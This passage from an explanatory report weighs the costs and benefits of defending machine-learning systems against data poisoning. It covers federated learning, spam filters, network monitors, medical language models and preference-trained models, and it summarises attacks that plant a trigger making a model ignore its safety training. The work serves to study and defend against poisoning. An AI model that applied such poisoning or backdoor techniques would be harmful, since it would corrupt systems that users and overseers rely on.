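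Far fewer models might be enough to stop this attack in practice. If the defender trained five, each would train on about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, and 100 were not enough to poison a single model. But the experiments did not include training sets that small for models this size. An attacker who could choose which models received the poison would need only about 750 documents to put 250 into each of three of the five models.

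### How many participants can an attacker control?

In federated learning, some researchers think the usual budgets are far too high. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were hostile. It gives the example of Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

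They argue for a maximum of 0.1% when the attacker can change only the data on a device, and 0.01% when the attacker must break into the device and send false updates. For Gboard, these limits are still a million and 100,000 phones. At their price of about $25 per phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of avoiding detection and keeping the attack working as the app changes. They point out that an attacker with this much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

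At these levels, the attacks did limited damage even when the server used a plain average:

| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | 0.1% of participants with poisoned data | 0.01% sending false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Shejwalkar and colleagues put the losses at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for false updates. They also appear to score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached, which could hide a later collapse. If 0.01% of participants are hostile and the server picks 50 in each round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But if the server takes a plain average of the updates, one enormous false update is enough to ruin the model.

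Norm bounding, which shortens any update above a set length, prevented most of the damage. Even when 1% of participants were hostile, the attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

Some defences designed for much larger attacks lost more accuracy than that even with no attack. On CIFAR-10 divided among 1,000 participants, norm bounding and the trimmed mean matched the plain average's accuracy of 86.6%. The median reached 84.2%, two certified methods 74.2% and 64.1%, and Krum only 46.9%. A defender who assumes too large an attack may therefore lose a lot of accuracy, although robust rules don't always reduce it, as the trimmed mean shows.

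Shejwalkar and colleagues took the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% from surveys of the field and discussions among experts. The limits depend on the assumption that the service can already stop one person from running huge numbers of fake accounts. The tests covered only attacks on overall accuracy, so the same numbers of participants might still be able to plant a backdoor.

The limits also don't fit small groups. In a federation of four hospitals, a single hostile hospital makes up 25% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues think it unlikely that professionally run organisations bound by contract would send false updates, and they found that poisoned user data had no effect in such groups. Their view rests partly on a judgement about hospitals and banks, and a defender who doubts that judgement has to plan for at least one hostile member.

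### Budgets measured in time

If one person can easily post any number of examples, neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned examples is a reliable limit. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes two limits based on time. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time between the first and last poisoned examples. Within these limits, the attacker can add or remove any amount of data.

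Their defence trains a new model every month on recent data, and the latest models vote. Suppose that 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, classify a new headline. Twenty vote for "politics", and the four oldest vote for "travel". An attacker who started seven months ago can corrupt at most seven models, and even if all seven switched to "travel", "politics" would still win by 13 to 11. After eight months, the vote could be tied.

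If each model instead trains on three months of data, a seven-month attack can reach nine models, because the last poisoned month remains in the training data for two more models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines published by HuffPost between 2012 and 2017. A model trained on the latest month alone classified 54.09% of headlines correctly. Voting among 24 such models reduced clean accuracy only slightly. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the guarantee held against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. A company that already retrains every month can keep its old models, so the method requires little extra training.

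The loss of accuracy is small partly because of the task. News changes quickly, so a model trained on one month of data did slightly better overall than one trained on twelve. The guarantee also assumes that nobody poisoned the training data of the pretrained language model that these models relied on.

The dates must be trustworthy too. An attacker who buys an expired domain can put a new image behind an address that has been on a list for years. If the defender dates the image by when its address was listed, the image will seem to predate the attack. The defender has to use the download date instead, but if all the images were downloaded in the same week, the dates can't separate old data from new.

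### Setting and testing a budget

A defender can estimate the budget from the ways in which data enter the system:

1. List everyone who can add or change training data, including users, websites, suppliers and staff.
2. Estimate how many accounts or websites an attacker could afford, given what the attack might be worth. If there are only a few suppliers, assume that at least one could be hostile.
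3. Multiply by the most data each one could add before somebody noticed and removed it.
4. Allow for any copies that the training program makes.
5. Convert the total to the unit that the guarantee uses.

An attack can become several times larger when a system generates multiple training examples from each input. *Rapid Poison* (2026) studies a system that generates about 3.3 examples per input, so an attacker needs 18 inputs to control 1% of 6,000 training examples.

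Suppose an online shop trains a model on a million reviews. It thinks an attacker could buy 500 accounts, post four reviews a day from each and go unnoticed for ten days. The attacker could then add 20,000 reviews, so the budget should be about 2%. If the shop uses at most five reviews from any account, the attacker can add only 2,500, and the budget falls to 0.25%. The cap discards some reviews from honest customers who write a lot, but that may reduce accuracy less than a defence against 2% poison would. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments, limiting how much data each participant could contribute was an effective defence against poisoning.

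These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the defender should also calculate the guarantee for attacks two, five and ten times as large. Some defences fail suddenly as the attack grows. Suppose 20 hospitals each send a number, the honest numbers all lie between 0 and 1, and the server drops the two highest and two lowest before averaging the other 16. With two hostile hospitals, the result stays between 0 and 1. If three hostile hospitals each send 1,600, one of those values remains and moves the average by about 100. The median would stay between 0 and 1 even with nine hostile hospitals.

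If the defender is confident that at most two hospitals could be hostile, the trimmed mean may be the better choice because it uses more of the honest data. If three could realistically be hostile, the defender should drop more values or use the median, and measure how much clean accuracy falls as a result.

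## Where is a conservative defence worth its cost?

A conservative defence gives up some performance on clean data to limit the damage from an attack. The defence might lower accuracy by 2 points for both an online shop and a bank, but with a poisoned model the shop might have two days of poor sales, while the attack might cost the bank several million dollars. To decide whether the defence is worth using, the defender has to measure the lost performance and the harm from an attack in the same unit, such as money.

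### Comparing cost and harm

Suppose that a defence costs c every month, whether or not anyone attacks, and prevents harm H in a month with an attack. If the probability of an attack in any month is p, the defence lowers the expected loss when

$$pH>c$$

The break-even probability is therefore c/H. This is the same calculation used for defences A, B and C, with harm in place of error.

H depends partly on how quickly the defender reacts. Let h be the harm per day, t the number of days until the defender has noticed the attack and replaced the model, F the harm that nobody can undo, and s the share of all this that the defence prevents. Then

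$$H=s\,(ht+F)$$

A shop's product recommendations bring in $200,000 of profit a month (all figures in both cases are invented). A defence would make the recommendations slightly worse and reduce that profit by 1%, or $2,000 a month. An attack that promotes bad products would cost $3,000 a day. The shop would notice within a day and retrain overnight on older data, so the attack would last about two days and cost $6,000. If the defence prevents 80% of this loss, H is $4,800 and the break-even probability of an attack is 42% a month.

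The shop doesn't know p, but thinks it is between 1% and 20%. That whole range is well below the break-even probability of 42%, so the shop should do without the defence, and a better estimate of p wouldn't change the decision. If the shop took three weeks to notice and replace the model, H would rise to $50,400 and the break-even probability would fall to 4%. The decision would then depend on whether p is above 4%.

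Suppose a defence for a bank's fraud detector would block more genuine payments, at a cost of $20,000 a month. Without it, a successful attack would cost the bank $5 million in unrecoverable theft. If the defence prevents 60% of that loss, H is $3 million and the break-even probability is 0.67% a month, or about one attack every twelve and a half years.

Suppose the bank thinks p could be either 0.1% or 5%. If p is 0.1%, the defence costs the bank $17,000 a month on average. If p is 5%, it saves the bank $130,000 a month. The bank should use the defence if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that p is 5%. It can't settle the question from its own records, because even if p were at its break-even value, there would be a 67% chance of five years without an attack.

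Both calculations treat a dollar lost as equally bad however large the total loss is. A bank that could not survive losing $5 million has reason to defend itself at a lower probability of attack. Both also assume that p is the same with or without a defence. If leaving the shop undefended attracted an attack every other month, the defence would be worth its cost there too.

The hardest figure to estimate may be s. Tests against known attacks can make it look too high, and even with a certificate, the defender has to estimate the loss without the defence.

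### Spam filters

The SpamBayes experiments are now mostly of historical interest, since the filter learned from little more than word counts. But the researchers measured both the benefit of a defence and the loss in ordinary performance, so we can apply the test to their results.

The defence was a rule called Reject On Negative Impact. To check a message, Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 20 others, then again with that message added, and compared the two versions on 50 more. They repeated this five times with different samples and rejected the message if it caused too many mistakes. Adding a dictionary-attack email made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A cut-off between the two figures caught every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

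Some of the same researchers later tested the rule on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. In the attacks, 1% of the messages were poison.

| Attack | Legitimate mail classified correctly without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Common words from online newsgroups | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |

The rule rejected about 3% of genuine training messages and lowered accuracy on legitimate mail by 2 points. It prevented a loss of 31 points from the English dictionary attack, so it breaks even if the probability of that attack is 2/31, or about 6%. For the strongest attack, the break-even probability is about 2%. Without an attack, the rule also raised the share of spam that the filter recognised from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the genuine messages it rejected had made spam harder to recognise.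 A user who cares enough about catching spam might want the rule even if nobody attacks.

The researchers' unoptimised version took about a hundred times as long to train. The rule also did little against an attack on one chosen email. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, and so sent easier-to-spot poison, the rule removed only a quarter of the attack emails. The filter still misjudged 79% of the targets, compared with all of them without the rule. The checks use other people's messages or older ones, which may have little in common with the email the attacker wants to block. Someone worried about a rival interfering with a bid would therefore need a much smaller H than someone worried about the whole inbox.

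Nelson and colleagues tried another defence, which reset the filter's score thresholds after training. It stopped the filter from classifying any legitimate mail as spam during a dictionary attack. But even when only 1% of the inbox was poison, almost all the spam ended up in the "unsure" category. A user who has to read through that category gets little benefit from the filter.

### Network monitors

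In another early example, the defence reduced ordinary performance by almost nothing. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a program designed to detect floods of traffic meant to knock a computer offline. Traffic on a large network tends to rise and fall in a few regular patterns. On Abilene, the American research network that supplied their data, four patterns accounted for most of the variation. The program learns these patterns from a week of traffic and raises an alarm when too much new traffic doesn't fit them.

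An attacker who plans to send a flood along one route can first add irregular traffic, called chaff, to that route during the training week. This increases the variation, so the program learns to treat large swings there as normal. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the network. In one version, the attacker sees only the traffic on a single link and adds chaff whenever that link is already busy.

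The program looks for directions with high variance, and a few extreme values can greatly change the variance. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. Suppose five readings on a link are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their variance is 2 and their median absolute deviation is 1. If the attacker adds 20 units of chaff to the busiest reading, the variance rises to 82, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently, because large deviations were more common in the real traffic than a normal distribution would predict.

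Rubinstein and colleagues report that with moderate amounts of chaff, the original program did little better than random guessing, while ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. With no poisoning, they found no significant difference between the two programs in either kind of error. If c is close to zero, even a small chance of attack justifies the defence. These results come from one detector on one network, though, so operators would need to check for extra false alarms on their own traffic.

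### Medical language models

In medicine, H can be very high, but the guarantees described so far may reduce ordinary performance too much. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, and the usual medical benchmarks didn't reveal the damage.

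Both t and F are therefore likely to be large. A developer who relies on benchmarks may not notice the attack for months, and retraining the model doesn't help a patient who has already had the wrong treatment.

A guarantee from voting would leave each model with very little training data. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or 2,000 articles of 500 tokens each. To withstand that many poisoned articles, the developer would need at least 4,000 voting models, each trained on at most 25 million tokens.

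Alber and colleagues instead check the model's statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. According to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning*, a company's summary of the study, this check caught more than 90% of the misinformation, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of bad passages caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The two figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

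These false alarms count against the defence, since someone has to check them or the model has to withhold a correct answer. But the same check can also catch errors that nobody planted, so it can prevent harm even when p is zero. It may also help against attackers who use misleading prompts or further training without touching the original training data, as in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025).

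The knowledge graph gives no guarantee. It could reject a correct statement about a new drug that the database doesn't include yet, and it might miss an answer that contains only true statements but leaves out a warning. Names of specific medications were among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, according to Alber and colleagues' supplementary data. An attacker who writes about one of them has less genuine text to compete with, so these topics may be easier to poison and harder to check.

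### Models trained on people's preferences

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a reward model first, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on them directly. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how much data an attacker needs to steer a model trained either way.

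An attacker who can only reverse people's existing choices has less freedom than one who can write new examples. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that each reversal's effect on the finished model is also indirect and hard to predict.

But even limited attacks can work. In one called RankPoison, a hostile rater reverses selected choices to teach the model to write longer answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the attack barely affected the model's behaviour on other prompts. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a more dangerous attack by Rando and Tramèr, who used poisoned preferences to plant a trigger that makes a model ignore its safety training. Larger models were not necessarily more resistant, and they often applied the poisoned behaviour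 more widely.

PoisonBench, a set of tests for this kind of attack, found a log-linear relationship between the amount of poison and its effect. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the poisoned share, raising that share from 0.1% to 1% adds as much damage as raising it from 1% to 10%. A filter that removes 90% of the poison would then undo only one such increase in damage, so s could be much lower than 90%.

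A developer could ask three people to judge each pair of answers and use the majority choice. Suppose that 5% of raters are hostile and always pick the worse answer, while honest raters pick the better one 95% of the time. With one rating per pair, the hostile raters add about 4.8 percentage points of wrong choices. With three, they add about 1.9 points. If honest raters are right only 80% of the time, the hostile raters add about 4 points with either one rating or three, because honest raters often split and leave a hostile one to decide.

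Asking three people to judge each comparison triples the labelling work, but it also reduces honest mistakes. It makes more sense for questions with a clear answer, such as whether a piece of code works, than for questions of taste. The certified training and voting methods from earlier sections are alternatives, but they have been tried only in simplified settings or against a few attacks.

### Who loses the accuracy

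The test uses a single figure for the loss in ordinary performance, which can hide large losses for a small group. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, of which 200 come from people with a rare condition. A filter discards the 500 most unusual records, including 120 from the rare group. This removes 60% of that group's data and less than 4% of everyone else's. If accuracy for the rare group then falls from 80% to 50% and stays the same for other patients, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points.

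Robust averages can also disadvantage small or unusual groups, as happened to the rarer digits in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment and to the hospitals with unusual updates in Malkani's.

Spam filters can lose rare but useful data too. The rejection rule might discard a new kind of spam because it looks unlike earlier spam and more like legitimate mail, so the filter would be slower to learn about it. The researchers who tested the rule warned of this but could not say how much it would matter in practice.

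Preference data is hard to defend because honest people disagree. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists systematic differences between raters, difficult questions and a shortage of experts as sources of noise. If 10 of 100 raters speak a dialect and prefer answers written in it, a filter that removes the 10 raters who disagree most with the majority might remove those same 10.

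Leaving the data undefended can also hurt small groups, because an attacker needs less poison to outweigh their data. In the hospital example, 100 poisoned records are only 1% of the clean dataset, but if the attacker puts them all in the rare group, they make up a third of its records. For normally distributed data, that is enough to move the group's median by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The same records spread among the other patients would move those patients' median by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

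This makes filtering each group separately less effective. If the hospital discarded the most unusual 5% of each group, it would lose only 10 genuine records from the rare group instead of 120. But if the attacker added 100 records to that group, the filter would remove at most 15 of them.

Methods that limit the influence of unusual data, such as centred clipping, can preserve some of the information that a filter would discard, but the unusual group still has less influence on the model. A person could also review the records a filter rejects. At five minutes each, 500 records would take about 42 hours, which a hospital might accept for a model it trains once a year. A company with millions of new examples a day would have to review only a sample.

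Whichever method it uses, the defender should measure c separately for each group the model serves. A small average loss does not justify the defence if one group's loss is too large.

### Provenance and rollback

Several conditions make a conservative defence more or less attractive:

| Condition | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|
| Anyone can contribute training data | Raises p |
| A capable attacker stands to gain and can study the system | Raises p, and lowers s for simple filters |
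| Harm is severe or irreversible | Raises F |
| Problems take a long time to notice | Raises t |
| The defence barely affects clean performance | Lowers c |
| Few people would gain from an attack | Lowers p |
| The defender can quickly return to an older model | Lowers t |
| All the data come from known, vetted contributors | Lowers p |

The defender can change some of these conditions directly, often for less than a conservative defence would cost. Suppose the bank could train its detector only on cases that its own staff had investigated. This control over provenance, meaning where the data came from and who has handled them, costs $8,000 a month and cuts the probability of attack from 2.55% (the average of the bank's two estimates) to 0.5%. The bank's monthly figures would then be:

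| Measure | Cost | Expected loss from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $127,500 | $127,500 |
| Conservative defence | $20,000 | $51,000 | $71,000 |
| Control over provenance | $8,000 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| Both | $28,000 | $10,000 | $38,000 |

The conservative defence is worth using by itself, but not once the bank controls where its data come from. At a probability of 0.5%, it would save only $15,000 a month. A defender who considers each measure separately could therefore pay for more protection than makes sense.

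Controlling provenance also has drawbacks. The bank would learn nothing from cases its staff hadn't investigated, and a dishonest employee could still poison the rest. Provenance is also much harder to control when a language model is trained on web pages. A checksum can show that a page hasn't changed since someone listed it, but the page may already have contained misinformation.

Rolling back to an older model works only if that model is clean. Rubinstein and colleagues describe a "Boiling Frog" attack on network monitors that retrain every week. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after, so every new version of the detector accepts slightly more than the last. This attack was as effective as the faster ones and used far less chaff, though it took longer. If the operator notices after eight weeks, last week's model is already badly compromised. The operator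 has to work out when the attack began and restore a copy from before then, which is now two months out of date.

Rollback is also less useful against a backdoor, since the defender may not notice anything until the attacker uses the trigger. For the shop, an attack shows up quickly in sales, so keeping old models and monitoring sales may be enough. For the bank or a medical model, an attack may go unnoticed until it has caused harm.

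### Official advice and use in practice

NIST's March 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning describes risk by how threatened a system is and how severe the outcome would be, which correspond roughly to p and H. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Following the guide is voluntary, and it sets no legal standard.

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, a textbook chapter from eCampusOntario that draws on NIST's work, describes four kinds of defence: cleaning the data, making training more robust, inspecting the finished model, and repairing it. It advises developers to weigh robustness against accuracy in each application. If a developer already needs differential privacy to protect people's data, for example, it also gives some protection against poisoning with no further loss of accuracy.

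Commenting on an earlier edition of the guide, NIST acknowledged that existing defences against attacks on AI were "incomplete at best". Co-author Alina Oprea said an attacker could carry out a poisoning attack with a few dozen training examples.

The certified defences in earlier sections were tested in research experiments, mostly on standard datasets, and those tests are not evidence that companies use them. Losing as much accuracy as voting did on ImageNet would be hard to justify for many products. NIST says most industrial uses of AI are still predictive systems, such as classifiers, rather than systems that generate text or images. Certificates are more practical for some predictive systems, especially when the model is small or the defender already trusts most of the data.
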